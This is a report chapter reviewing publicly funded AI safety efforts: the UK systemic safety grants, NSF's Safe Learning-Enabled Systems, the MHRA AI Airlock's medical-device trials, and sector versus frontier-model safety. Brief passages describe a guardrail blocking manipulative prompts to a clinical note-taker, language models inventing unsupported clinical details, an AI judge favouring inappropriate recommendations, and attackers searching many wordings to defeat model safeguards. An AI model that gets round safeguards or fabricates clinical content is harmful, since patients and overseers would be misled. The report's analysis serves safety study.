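AI could make the checks more valuable by giving reviewers more work. A design tool can produce dozens of versions of a protocol in a day, and a change to the visit schedule in one version can break a safety rule elsewhere in the protocol. A computer can repeat every check on every version, which leaves reviewers more time for the medical question. Kalvaci, who develops protocol-design tools at Lindus, also wants people to oversee every critical decision (*Agentic AI and the human element*). The danger is that a busy committee will take "verified" to mean that the whole trial is sound.

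Lindus and Oxford could test the value of formal checks without a new trial by applying their system to old protocols that companies later had to correct. They would count how many of those errors it finds and how many false alarms it raises. If it finds few errors that the original reviewers missed, the objection is right.

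## Small research grants: the UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants and the US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

ARIA's pilots each started with a system that somebody wanted to build, such as a controller for mobile cells or a tool for designing trials. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, instead gave small grants to researchers to study what happens when hospitals, markets or power grids come to rely on AI. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, gave larger grants for making the AI systems themselves safe and required a detailed safety plan from every applicant.

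### What "systemic" safety means

Suppose an AI drafts the letters that a hospital sends to family doctors when patients go home, and 2% of its drafts contain a serious error. Hospital doctors catch nine in ten of these errors, so 0.2% of the letters go out with a serious error. The supplier then releases a better model that makes serious errors in only 1% of drafts. After months of nearly perfect drafts, the hospital doctors read less carefully and catch only six in ten errors, so 0.4% of the letters now go out with a serious error, twice as many as before.

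Testing only the model would reveal the improvement but miss the harm. The AI Security Institute defines systemic AI safety as understanding and reducing the risks to society from deploying AI, beyond the capabilities of individual models. Researchers therefore study the hospital, including its staff and procedures, as well as the software.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, a project on misinformation could help people recognise trustworthy content online, but training a model to make fewer factual errors was outside the scheme. The institute also suggested studying whether AI could make several transport systems fail at once, and how organisations would cope if a model they depended on suddenly became unavailable. It was most interested in problems likely to arise within two to five years.

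### Twenty projects from 300 applications

The UK government announced the scheme in May 2024 with £8.5 million in funding. According to the government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase would spend £4 million on about 20 projects, with up to £200,000 for each. In this phase, the institute wanted to gain an initial understanding of the risks in important sectors, expand the research community, and find some promising remedies to support in later phases.

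More than 300 teams applied for the UK grants. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers reduced these to 82, an expert panel assessed the shortlist, and the institute chose the final 20. The projects were to last about 12 months. Only about a quarter dealt mainly with infrastructure, transport, industrial hazards or health. Others covered subjects such as court decisions, disinformation and the privacy risks of smart glasses and other wearable devices.

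### Five agents and a mobile network

A team at the University of Leeds studied what can go wrong when several AI agents manage a mobile network together. One agent might reserve part of the radio spectrum using its own measurements while another follows a plan based on different data, and customers could lose their connections. A simpler case of the same problem is two programs that each switch off a cell because the other one is on.

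*Safety and Risk Pathways in Cooperative Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Nezami, Bano and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of five agents built from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. A planner proposed solutions, a coordinator chose one, an allocator turned it into a step-by-step method, and a coder wrote the program. An analyser checked the program and sent it back if it found faults. The researchers also gave the agents "personas", instructions about priorities such as avoiding risk or sharing capacity fairly.

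The researchers tried 32 combinations of personas on five questions. Feedback raised the analyser's average score from about 10 in the first run to between 46 and 48 in later ones, and a few combinations scored close to 100. The median score settled at 40, which the researchers took to mean that most combinations did moderately well or better.

A second paper by Nezami, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), *Decision-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Persona-Driven Multi-Agent Systems in O-RAN*, tested 243 combinations on two tasks, saving energy and balancing the load between cells. This time they used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. The agents had three attempts at each program, and the average scores out of 100 were as follows.

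| Part of the score | First attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the code | 74.1 | 81.0 |
| Behaviour when run | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| Compliance with policy | 100 | 100 |
| "Formal guarantees" | 56.9 | 94.0 |
| Average | 72.5 | 83.4 |

About 85% of the improvement came from the "formal guarantees", which are light checks on things like error handling and whether the program always gives the same output for the same input. They are much weaker than the proofs ARIA wanted, and a program could pass them all and still switch off every mobile cell in a town. The programs' behaviour when run, which matters more to someone making a phone call, did not improve at all.

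The persona scores are also hard to read as evidence of safety. On the load-balancing task, an allocator told to be efficient scored 0.77 and one told to be fair scored 0.50. But the judge scored each allocator against criteria specific to its persona, so the gap does not show that the efficient allocator would run a network more safely. GPT-4o mini also both performed the task and judged the results, and a model may miss its own mistakes.

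The most useful finding is that changing one agent can affect the others. The efficient persona raised the allocator's score but lowered the other agents' scores by 1.25% on average. The effect is small, but operators have a reason to retest the whole team whenever they change one agent.

Nezami and colleagues experimented on a small model that was almost two years old, which cannot support their conclusion that frontier models do not yet reason well enough about several goals at once. The best models of 2026 might do much better. None of the tests used a live network or counted lost connections. The team published its code, so other researchers can repeat the work with newer models. Three of the second paper's authors work for Ericsson, Amazon's cloud business and GSMA, and Nezami has moved to GSMA, so the project has probably helped to build the research community that the institute wanted.

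### A shared fault in thousands of cars

Companies train and test automated cars partly on synthetic data, such as computer-generated street scenes, because real recordings of rare events are hard to get. A team at Coventry University studied how faults in this data could spread from one car to a fleet and then to a city's traffic.

Suppose the synthetic scenes never show an ambulance approaching from behind, and cars trained on them fail to make way 2% of the time. If an ambulance has to pass 30 of these cars on one journey and their failures are independent, it has a 45% chance of being blocked at least once, even though a 2% failure rate may look acceptable in a test of one car. If several manufacturers buy their data from the same supplier, switching to another make of car will not help.

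In *Systemic Risk of Using AI-Generated Synthetic Data in Autonomous Vehicle Development*, a Coventry University team planned to combine generative AI with simulators for single cars and for city traffic. The team worked with HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle-testing company, and intended to produce standard methods for judging synthetic data and policy recommendations. Such methods could help settle the doubts about artificial images left by the German train project.

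Coventry University values the project at £253,000, which probably includes costs the grant did not cover. Its *Systemic AI Safety via Risk Assessment of Synthetic Data* lists the work as finished in January 2026 but gives no findings.

### A regulator as the researcher

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, won a grant with Emlyn Square to study AI in high-hazard environments. HSE's responsibilities include chemical plants and other sites where an accident could kill many people.

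HSE says it has examined how AI interacts with process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks), but it does not give its findings. On an earlier page, HSE described its work for the institute as a feasibility study of AI in supply chains for net-zero technologies, so the subject may have changed.

HSE's main advantage is that it can act on what it learns. It plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how safety law applies to AI. If the research improves that guidance, a £200,000 grant could affect thousands of workplaces, but HSE has not said whether the research will improve it. HSE is also starting research on how people in hazardous industries perform when they leave more of their thinking to AI, the same problem seen in the hospital doctors who stop reading carefully.

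In health, the company Newton's Tree received a grant for CLIO, a project on introducing and overseeing language models in clinical work. The company does not appear to have published any results from the project.

### From safety to security

The first phase used less than half of the £8.5 million. The government had said the remaining £4.5 million would become available in later phases, but it is unclear what happened to that money.

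In February 2025, the month the Coventry project began, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Three weeks later it opened a separate £5 million Challenge Fund, again with grants of up to £200,000 but with different aims. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes a fund for research on the misuse of AI, human control over AI systems, alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) and the protection of critical systems. Researchers could therefore work on the models themselves, which the systemic grants had ruled out.

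The Challenge Fund was open to researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world, while the earlier scheme required a British applicant. The fund also gave priority to ideas that would not go ahead without its support. This is a sensible answer to the objection that public money often pays for work that would have happened anyway, although applicants have an obvious reason to say they need the grant.

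*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical account of AI governance, argues that the institute's change of name from safety to security was a real loss because it removed the concerns of civil society from the institute's scope. This seems fair for subjects such as the effect of AI on workers, which several of the systemic grants covered. The change matters less for infrastructure, because the Challenge Fund still included failures of AI in healthcare and energy grids. But a researcher with a question about hospital routines now had to compete with people trying to stop AI from helping criminals.

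### What American applicants had to show

NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023. A learning-enabled system is one with a part that learns from data, such as a robot that uses a neural network to recognise people. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

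Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, gave $5 million, a quarter of the money, because it was concerned about the risks of advanced AI. Its staff could not take part in any of the proposals.

NSF accepted that verifying a learned component for every possible input might be impossible, and allowed evidence from systematic tests in realistic but difficult conditions instead of a mathematical proof. It returned proposals without review if they lacked any of four required sections. For a robot that carries medicines around a hospital, those sections might contain the following.

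| Required section | What an applicant might write |
|---|---|
| Components | A neural network finds people in camera images, and a simple program controls the brakes |
| Rationale | The robot must stop before it reaches a person, because many patients are frail |
| Safety plan | The rule holds if the robot starts braking at least 0.6 metres away and the floor is dry. A program calculates the stopping distance at each speed |
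| Validation | Tests in simulated corridors, then with a real robot and padded dummies |

The assumption about the floor matters because the robot might slide 0.4 metres on a dry floor and 1 metre on a wet one if it locks its wheels at 2 metres per second. It would then stop in time on most days but hit someone when the floor had just been mopped. Once the assumption is written down, the hospital can keep the robot off wet floors or limit it to 1.5 metres per second.

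NSF also excluded projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate in general. This rule forced applicants to think about rare and dangerous cases, which have little effect on average accuracy. NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers too, so the American programme left out much of what the British institute would soon prioritise.

Applicants for the larger US grants had to experiment on a real system, although it could be a small-scale one. This requirement was stricter than the British scheme's, but researchers had four years to meet it.

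### Searching for a crash

In its first round, NSF gave 11 projects $10.9 million, an average of nearly $1 million each. One project, at Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to keep AI-controlled power systems safe in rare events. In another, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of South Carolina are designing a system called Data-enabled Simplex, which appears to build on the simplex architecture and its simple fallback.

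The University of Virginia received $800,000 for CRASH, which puts automated driving software into situations where it is likely to fail. A second AI learns by trial and error to create these situations, for example by having another car cut in at the worst moment. The situations have to be realistic, because no car can avoid every vehicle that swerves into it. The researchers then use the failures to improve the driving software.

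Suppose another driver cuts in front of an automated car in a particular way once every 10 million miles, and the car crashes in half of these cases. A simulator that copies everyday traffic would need about 10 million miles to produce the situation once, whereas an AI that searches for situations that cause crashes might find it in an afternoon. But the company would still need records of real traffic to learn how often the situation occurs, and therefore how much the fault matters. If it occurs every 10 million miles, the fault would cause one crash every 20 million miles, but if it occurs every 100,000 miles, the fault would cause one every 200,000.

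The best-known result so far is the Virginia team's win in a race for driverless cars. NSF says its support played a key role in the win, though it links the CRASH framework to a different NSF award held by the same lead researcher. The win is good evidence that the team's software can react quickly at high speed, but weak evidence about how it would handle city streets, because a racetrack has no cyclists, roadworks or children.

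### Learning from a slip

One of two projects at the University of Pennsylvania is about robots that meet unexpected conditions. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, describes a cycle in which the researchers train a robot for the problems they can foresee, let it work in a real environment, and use the problems they didn't foresee to improve the next version. They planned to test this on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise.

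The researchers also want to measure which data are most useful for safety. If a robot takes 10,000 steps and only 50 are on a wet floor, only those 50 help it estimate how often it slips on wet floors. If the true chance of slipping is 20%, the estimate could be wrong by 11 percentage points, and another million steps on dry ground would not improve it.

Nikolai Matni, who leads the project, told Mallon, "I'm okay with losing a few robots." That is reasonable in a laboratory, but a railway could not let trains hit fallen trees to learn how to avoid them. For trains or cars, researchers would have to collect dangerous examples from simulations or near misses and show that these were good substitutes for real collisions. Mallon's article describes the project's plans at its start, so it includes no results from the robot.

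NSF made further awards after the first 11. CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* describes one for finding and fixing faults in driving software, and its *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes another for combining two kinds of machine learning. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now marks the programme as archived. The longest projects could continue until 2027 or 2028, so it is too early for a final judgement.

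### What £200,000 can buy

If a researcher costs a university £100,000 a year including overheads, £200,000 pays for two researchers for one year. Hiring staff and agreeing terms for using a company's data may take up the first months.

Two people can still take the early steps of a safety case in the remaining time. They can interview a hospital's staff and list the ways an AI tool could cause harm. They can also build a set of test problems or try out a new method in simulation, as the Leeds team did.

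Teams on these grants cannot gather long-term evidence from the field. Even if a team quickly persuaded ten hospitals to use an AI tool and observed them all for six months without a serious failure, it would have only five hospital-years of evidence. By the same calculation as for traffic lights and cars, it could be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.6 serious failures per hospital per year. A hospital would be unlikely to accept a tool that might seriously fail every 20 months.

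A certified product is even less likely. The German train project had about a hundred times the funding of one British grant and still ended with an unconvincing safety case. The larger American grants can pay for a prototype and several years of experiments, but a company would have to turn the prototype into a product and get it approved.

The best argument for small grants is that they let a funder try many ideas cheaply. If each of 20 projects has a one in ten chance of producing a method worth developing, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. But the funder gains little from a success unless somebody pays to develop it. The institute planned to support promising remedies in later phases, so the uncertainty over the remaining £4.5 million matters more than the size of the first grants.

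Small grants also take up applicants' time. If each of the 300 applications took ten working days to write, applicants spent about 14 years of work on them, while the 20 grants paid for about 40 years of work. A funder can reduce the time spent on applications by asking for a two-page outline first.

Neither funder mentions an independent evaluation on its programme pages. The British scheme would be fairly easy to study, because the 62 unfunded shortlisted teams provide a natural comparison group. An evaluator could find out how many of them did the research anyway and whether regulators or companies used the results. With only 20 funded projects, the comparison could detect only a large effect. If 75% of the funded teams and 65% of the others had produced a usable method, for example, the difference could easily be due to chance.

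## A regulator's test scheme: the MHRA's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which oversees medicines and medical devices in the UK, has run the AI Airlock since spring 2024. The scheme lets developers of medical AI work with the agency on whether a regulator would accept their safety methods while they are still building the product. A university team with a small grant can develop a promising method without ever learning this.

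In Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. The maker's stated purpose also helps determine the device's risk class. Makers of most devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, declare for themselves that their devices meet the rules. Devices in higher classes need a certificate from an Approved Body, an organisation the MHRA has authorised to assess devices. The rules date from 2002 and are largely designed for devices that behave the same way throughout their lives.

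### What the public money buys

According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 application*, participants pay no fee but must fund their own studies and find their own data. Public money pays for the regulator's work, including its staff and workshops with outside experts.

The second phase had £1 million in funding, according to Business Wales' *AI Airlock Phase 2*. This comes to about £143,000 for each of its seven products, less than the largest of the UK's small safety grants. In April 2026 the MHRA announced another £3.6 million from the health department over three years.

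To be eligible, a product must be a medical device that uses AI, be likely to benefit patients, be new in some way, raise a regulatory problem and be ready for a trial. About 40 developers applied for the pilot, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The agency chose five, one of which dropped out when it became insolvent. For phase 2 it chose seven out of 51, grouping products that raised similar questions, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

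| Product | What it does | Question for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot, 2024–25** | | |
| AutoImpression (Philips) | Summarises radiology reports | Can AI-generated records help to test medical AI? |
| SmartGuideline (AutoMedica) | Answers doctors' questions from official guidelines | How can a developer reduce false statements? |
| OncoFlow | Prepares cancer cases for team meetings | How should AI explain its advice? |
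| FAMOS (Newton's Tree) | Monitors other companies' AI in hospitals | Can it spot problems before they cause harm? |
| **Phase 2, 2025–26** | | |
| TORTUS | Writes notes of consultations | When does a note-taker become a diagnostic device? |
| Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Supports people who are losing weight | When does wellness advice become medical? |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises hospital stays | How can its maker update it safely? |
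| Eye2Gene | Helps detect genetic eye diseases | How can anyone monitor it with so few patients? |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | Does it work equally well on all skin tones? |
| PANProfiler Colorectal (Panakeia) | Analyses slides of bowel tissue | Which measures of accuracy are suitable? |
| Octopath | Looks for cancer in tissue slides | How should its maker test and retrain it? |

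Only three of the phase 2 products (TORTUS, Safe Summarisation and PANProfiler) went through technical tests. Experts discussed the other four in workshops.

### A note-taker that might start diagnosing

TORTUS transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to draft a clinical note or referral letter. A doctor or nurse must review the draft before it enters the patient's record. When TORTUS AI, the company that makes the software, entered the Airlock, it had self-certified the software as a Class I device because its intended purpose was to document care, not to diagnose or treat anyone.

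A language model can go beyond that purpose without anyone asking it to. Khalil's post on the company's blog, *Hardening The Shell*, gives the example of a patient who takes paracetamol "when needed" and a note that lists 500 mg twice daily. Another doctor might change the patient's treatment because of that invented dose. The regulatory question was how far a note-taker can go beyond its purpose before it belongs in a higher class.

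TORTUS AI tested two safeguards and wrote up the results in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The Shell compares each piece of a note with the transcript and removes or rewrites anything the transcript does not support. The Context Guardrail screens what clinicians type into the extra-information box and is meant to block requests such as "include the most likely diagnosis". The company ran both on 493 simulated consultations, and then in the background of real ones.

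The company measured "drift", meaning unsupported text that could influence a clinical decision, such as a diagnosis or prescription. The Shell cut drift from 2.2% of the pieces of text to 0.3% in the simulations, a fall of 86%, and from 2.9% to 1.3% in real consultations, a fall of 55%. The Context Guardrail worked well in the simulations but made no significant difference in real consultations, because real clinicians were not trying to manipulate the software.

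These percentages are small, but the MHRA reports signs of drift in about 39% of whole real notes without the safeguards and 20% with them. One would expect these rates if errors were independent and a note had about 17 pieces, since 1 − 0.971^17 is 39% and 1 − 0.987^17 is 20%. One note in five is still a lot for a product whose class depends on not influencing clinical decisions.

The clinician's review is the remaining protection. With the Shell on, only about one piece of text in 90 had no support in the consultation. Clinicians may read less carefully when errors are that rare, as with the AI-written hospital letters. The MHRA now advises makers to monitor whether human review still works, for example by tracking how long clinicians spend on each note and how much of it they change.

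The tests did not lead to a ruling on TORTUS's class. The MHRA recommended new guidance explaining that a maker must keep a device within its intended purpose throughout the device's life, and suggested publishing each device's intended purpose when it is registered. TORTUS AI argued that intended purpose alone may not be enough to classify such products.

The MHRA has since deregulated some note-taking products and left NHS buyers to check them, according to an August 2026 entry by TORTUS AI's chief executive in the company's *Field notes from the team*. He recommended Class IIa, which involves an outside audit, as the clearest standard for buyers. That would favour his own company, which in June had described its product as a Class IIa device. It is unclear how much the Airlock influenced the deregulation or the product's classification.

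### False statements and AI judges

SmartGuideline reduces false statements by finding the relevant passages in official guidelines and basing its answers on them. In AutoMedica's main test, doctors found no false statements in 436 answers, compared with 23 in 436 from GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. This supports the method, but newer general models might do better than GPT-4o. By the same calculation as for trains and cars, 436 answers without an error show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 0.7%, so a service that answered 10,000 questions a day could still give nearly 70 false answers a day.

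Greater caution can also make a system less useful. An early version of SmartGuideline failed to answer 8.5% of questions, sometimes because of small differences in wording. The later version failed to answer only 1.1%, but wording could still affect whether it answered. It could list the "signs that indicate need for referral" for leg ulcers, but had no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

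Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so Philips tried using a language model as a judge. The company generated 4,000 artificial radiology reports, and two radiologists reviewed a sample of the judge's scores. They agreed with its accuracy scores 75% of the time and its completeness scores 65% of the time. The judge also gave higher marks to summaries that made recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as surgery. NHS England likewise concluded that an AI judge was not enough on its own.

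Human experts are not always a reliable standard either. Octopath reportedly finds 32% more dividing cells than pathologists do, and a chemical stain suggested that many of the extra ones were real. A test that treats the pathologists as correct would count all the extra cells as errors. The MHRA concluded that makers should justify their choice of comparison as well as their results.

### What an explanation is for

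OncoFlow compared simple rules with language models for extracting facts from cancer records. The rules were easier to explain but worked poorly on complicated reports. The best language model was up to 90% accurate, so the company needed ways to explain the more capable system, such as quoting the guideline behind each suggestion and estimating which facts had most influenced it.

In a survey of 16 clinicians, 12 said it was extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning, and only one was comfortable accepting advice without reasons. The survey shows what clinicians want, but not whether explanations help them catch mistakes. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer could make them less likely to question it. The MHRA's experts recognised the danger of over-reliance and recommended that systems also show what they have left out and how uncertain they are.

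### Thirty-nine missed cancers

An AI device can get worse without anyone changing its software. Suppose a tool finds 95% of lung cancers on chest X-rays when a hospital buys it. The hospital then gradually replaces its scanners, and the tool's detection rate falls by half a percentage point each month. If 100 patients a month have cancer, the tool will miss 39 more cancers over the year than at 95%. Staff could easily miss the decline between annual checks, because the tool still finds 89% of cancers in the twelfth month.

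The annual check could miss the problem too. Suppose the hospital reviews 100 confirmed cancers and investigates if the tool missed ten or more. If the tool had not changed, this limit would produce a false alarm about 3% of the time. But if the tool now detected only 89% of cancers, it would still have a one in three chance of passing. Adding up every result since the purchase works better. After nine months, the hospital would expect an unchanged tool to have missed 45 cancers, while this one would have missed about 67.

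Doctors may not learn about a missed cancer for months, so FAMOS checks for earlier signs by tracking changes in the images, in the AI's outputs and in how often staff agree with the AI. In an interim analysis of a trial at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow, the Glasgow readers agreed with the AI increasingly often, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable. The Glasgow readers were all trainees and some worked at night, whereas three of the four in Leeds had more than ten years' experience.

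The MHRA describes the Glasgow result as a pattern of over-reliance. That is plausible, but the readers may instead have learned when the AI was right. With four people at each site, one person could also account for the trend. Including some AI results known to be wrong would have helped distinguish these explanations.

It was also unclear who should act on a warning. The dashboard can show the same trend to the hospital, the manufacturer and the regulator, and each may assume another will investigate. The MHRA recommended guidance on setting alarm limits and following up when a device crosses them.

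### Agreeing on changes in advance

Makers of AI devices also change them deliberately, to correct errors or to adopt a supplier's better language model. A significant change can require a new assessment, but the existing guidance is old and hard to apply to AI. Makers may delay a useful correction for months out of excessive caution, or release a device that nobody has properly assessed.

A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this. At the first assessment, the maker and the Approved Body agree which changes the maker may introduce later and what evidence each will need. NHS England drafted such a plan for Safe Summarisation. According to the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, one question was whether the plan could cover replacing the underlying model, for example moving from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.6. A plan for that change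 might work as follows, with illustrative limits.

1. Scope. The maker may switch to a newer model from the same family, but the tool must not start recommending treatments.
2. Trigger. The maker considers a switch when the supplier releases a new model or when monitoring shows more errors.
3. Evidence. The new version summarises 300 test cases, and clinicians compare each summary with the patient's record. They must find no serious false statements, the same test of a 1% limit as for the German trains' obstacles.
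4. Release. A named clinician approves the change, and one hospital uses the new version first.
5. Return. If more than 1% of summaries in use contain a serious false statement, the maker goes back to the old version.

NHS England's plan permits or blocks a change based on the same measures that staff monitor every day. This is sensible because the maker cannot pass a special test and then ignore worse results in service. But NHS England tested the tool on synthetic data, so the plan has not yet been tested with real patients. Returning to the old version is possible only while the supplier still offers it.

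Some important changes involve no new software. If a clinic stops asking doctors to confirm DeepX AI's results, the same model becomes more dangerous because nobody catches its mistakes. The MHRA therefore wants makers to judge a change by how it affects people's use of the device, as well as by its technical size.

Draft UK regulations published in 2026 would give these plans a legal basis, but only for devices that an Approved Body oversees. They would not cover Class I devices, such as TORTUS when it joined the Airlock, or general laboratory tests, such as PANProfiler. Makers of those products would still have to decide for themselves when a change is significant.

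### Advice without approval

A developer in the Airlock can find out that its evidence is weak before it spends years collecting more of the same kind. Regulators also see how products behave outside a sales presentation. TORTUS gave the MHRA direct evidence that a safeguard that works in simulation can make no difference in a clinic, which the regulator can use when judging similar products.

Taking part in the Airlock does not bring approval, and FMAI Hub's *AI Airlock* notes that the MHRA made this clear. The agency did not review the pilot companies' technical files or see their test data, because it wanted to explore problems in the rules, not judge whether products met them. This keeps the Airlock from becoming an easy route to market, but it also means the published results rest largely on the companies' own work. Participants told evaluators that the scheme had raised their profile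 and made them look more legitimate, so a hospital could mistake participation for endorsement.

The regulator risks growing too close to companies. Project teams in the pilot met at least weekly, and in phase 2 MHRA staff helped companies interpret their findings and decide how to frame them. Approved Bodies, which may later assess the same products, are partners in the scheme. The MHRA's safeguards include declarations of interest, a separate expert committee and a governance board. One stakeholder called this arrangement a "firewall" that protected their independence. It probably helps, but the strongest protection would be to have different people assess the product later.

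The MHRA has paid for two outside evaluations. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham led the first, which included 29 interview sessions with 25 people, and the research agency Woodnewton carried out the second. Both found that participants valued the open discussions but had too little time. Technical experts in phase 2 wanted six to twelve months for testing, but companies had about five. The evaluations provide much more evidence about participants' experience than about whether the scheme made patients safer or approvals faster.

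One pilot company told Macrae's team that the work was "something we need to do anyway". This would be a serious objection to a grant, but it matters less here because the companies pay for their own tests and the public pays mainly for what the regulator learns.

Those lessons justify the scheme's cost only if they reach companies outside it. Eleven products have completed the scheme, out of about 90 applications. The pilot produced 40 recommendations and phase 2 another 31, but the reports are not official guidance, so other developers cannot rely on them when an Approved Body asks for evidence. Woodnewton found that the most consistent request was for clearer sector-wide guidance.

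The MHRA accepts this criticism and says turning the findings into guidance is a priority for phase 3. It has also passed the findings to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which can only advise, according to the Health Research Authority's *Why we're engaging with the AI Airlock*. Phase 3 opened on 6 October 2026 and focuses on monitoring devices after release, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*. Three years of funding allow the agency to run longer tests, and academics can now apply as well as manufacturers.

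## What the cases share, and how sector safety differs from frontier-model safety

By December 2026 the main publicly funded projects had reached the following stage. The ARIA pilots shared a budget of £5.4 million.

| Case | Funder and instrument | Amount | Evidence sought | Who must accept it | In use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER-ADS (automated cars) | ARIA pilot | £460,000 | Safety case for AI that drives, from simulation | Vehicle authorities | Published methods |
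| Net AI (mobile networks) | ARIA pilot | Share of £5.4m | Realistic tests of energy-saving decisions | Network operators | Test environments, no named operator |
| SAILS (medicine supply) | ARIA pilot | Share of £5.4m | World models and specifications that experts accept | Medicine companies and their regulators | Open-source modelling tool, company pilots |
| Birmingham and AstraZeneca (bioreactors) | ARIA pilot | Share of £5.4m | Formal safety specifications | Medicines inspectors | No published results |
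| Lindus Health and Oxford (trial design) | ARIA pilot | Share of £5.4m | Proofs about trial protocols | Ethics committees, drug regulators | No published results |
| safe.trAIn (regional trains) | German government and industry, consortium | €23m in total | Safety case for obstacle detection at SIL 2 | Rail safety authorities | Two published specifications, no train in service |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | UK AI Security Institute, small grants | £4m for 20 projects | Early understanding of risks | No formal approval | Papers and code |
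| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF and Open Philanthropy, research grants | $20m offered | Safety plan backed by proof or systematic tests | No formal approval | Research prototypes |
| AI Airlock (medical devices) | MHRA, test scheme | £1m for phase 2, then £3.6m over three years | Tests of products and their safeguards | Approved Bodies, for higher-risk devices | Some products in clinics, none approved by the scheme |

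The AI Airlock is the only scheme here with products in everyday use, and it did not pay companies to build them. TORTUS AI had certified its note-taker before joining. The other schemes mostly produced methods, tools and a better understanding of the problem, which is about all that pilots and research grants usually produce.

### What held the projects back

Much of the knowledge that keeps these systems safe is not written down. HASH needed more than 100 interviews to learn how supply-chain planners work, and the German train engineers had to ask experts to set limits that nobody could calculate. Such knowledge is expensive to collect and often applies to only one site.

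Data were scarcest for the events that matter most, such as a landslide on a railway or a flood that makes a whole town call for help. Most of the teams filled the gaps with simulations, which can mislead. One of TORTUS's safeguards, for example, worked well in simulated consultations but made no significant difference in real ones.

Updates also kept making the evidence out of date. The train project automatically repeated its tests after each change, NHS England drafted a plan of permitted changes, and European medicines regulators proposed allowing only fixed models in critical manufacturing. However, a plan of permitted changes covers only those that somebody foresaw, and a fixed model cannot receive a safety improvement without a new assessment.

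Some projects ran out of money between a pilot and daily use, and others could not convince the people who had to approve them. ARIA cancelled the phase that would have paid for finished products. The train project could afford a prototype, but one of its own inspectors found the safety case unconvincing. A larger budget would help the first kind of project much more than the second.

### How the sectors differ

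The sectors count failures in different ways, and some have a much better fallback than others.

| Sector | Failures counted per | Fallback | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cars | Mile | Slow down and pull over | Seconds, if there is a crash |
| Trains | Obstacle | Brake | Seconds |
| Mobile networks | Call or 15-minute period | Wake every cell | Minutes |
| Medicine supply | Shipment | Cold storage and quarantine, if the patient can wait | Days, or never if a spoiled vaccine looks normal |
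| Medical software | Image, answer or note | A clinician decides | Months, for a missed cancer |
| Trial design | Trial | Pause or stop the trial | Often years |

The delay before an error shows can matter more than the error rate. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a faulty update causes one error in every 1,000. If staff notice the fault within an hour, it will usually have caused at most one error, but after six months it will have caused about 1,800. A mobile operator can therefore learn a lot from a cautious trial in its live network, whereas the designer of a clinical trial needs most of the evidence before the trial begins.

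### Judging a use and judging an ability

All of these projects began with a particular job for the AI. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this kind of work "downstream" safety and work on frontier models "upstream" safety. Developers usually assess frontier models without knowing how customers will use them.

Their example of downstream safety is a humanoid robot. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its force. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. Engineers therefore cannot judge whether the robot is safe without knowing where it will work.

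A frontier developer sells the same model for thousands of purposes, so it assesses what the model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from the company's Claude models. The version that took effect in July 2026 calls for stronger protection when a model gains certain abilities, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons.

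Another threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate. In the company's example, a normal year of progress improves models as much as a ninefold increase in computing power would. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Railway standards have no such threshold, because a better obstacle detector does not speed up the development of the next one.

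Dangers are also harder to identify in frontier models. Sector engineers often search for hazards with a list of questions. For a pipe in a chemical plant, they ask what would happen if the flow stopped, became too strong or carried the wrong substance. McDermid and colleagues point out that this works because a conventional system has a narrow purpose, so engineers can say what would count as a deviation. A model that writes poems, controls other software and answers medical questions has no such narrow purpose, so the list is much harder to write.

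Random testing is also a less reliable guide to risk when misuse is deliberate, because an attacker searches for a system's weakest point, unlike a hazard such as fog that defeats a car's sensors. Suppose a model's safeguards fail for one in every 100,000 wordings of a dangerous request. A developer who tests 1,000 random wordings has a 99% chance of finding no failure. An attacker whose software tries 100,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and can then publish the wording that worked.

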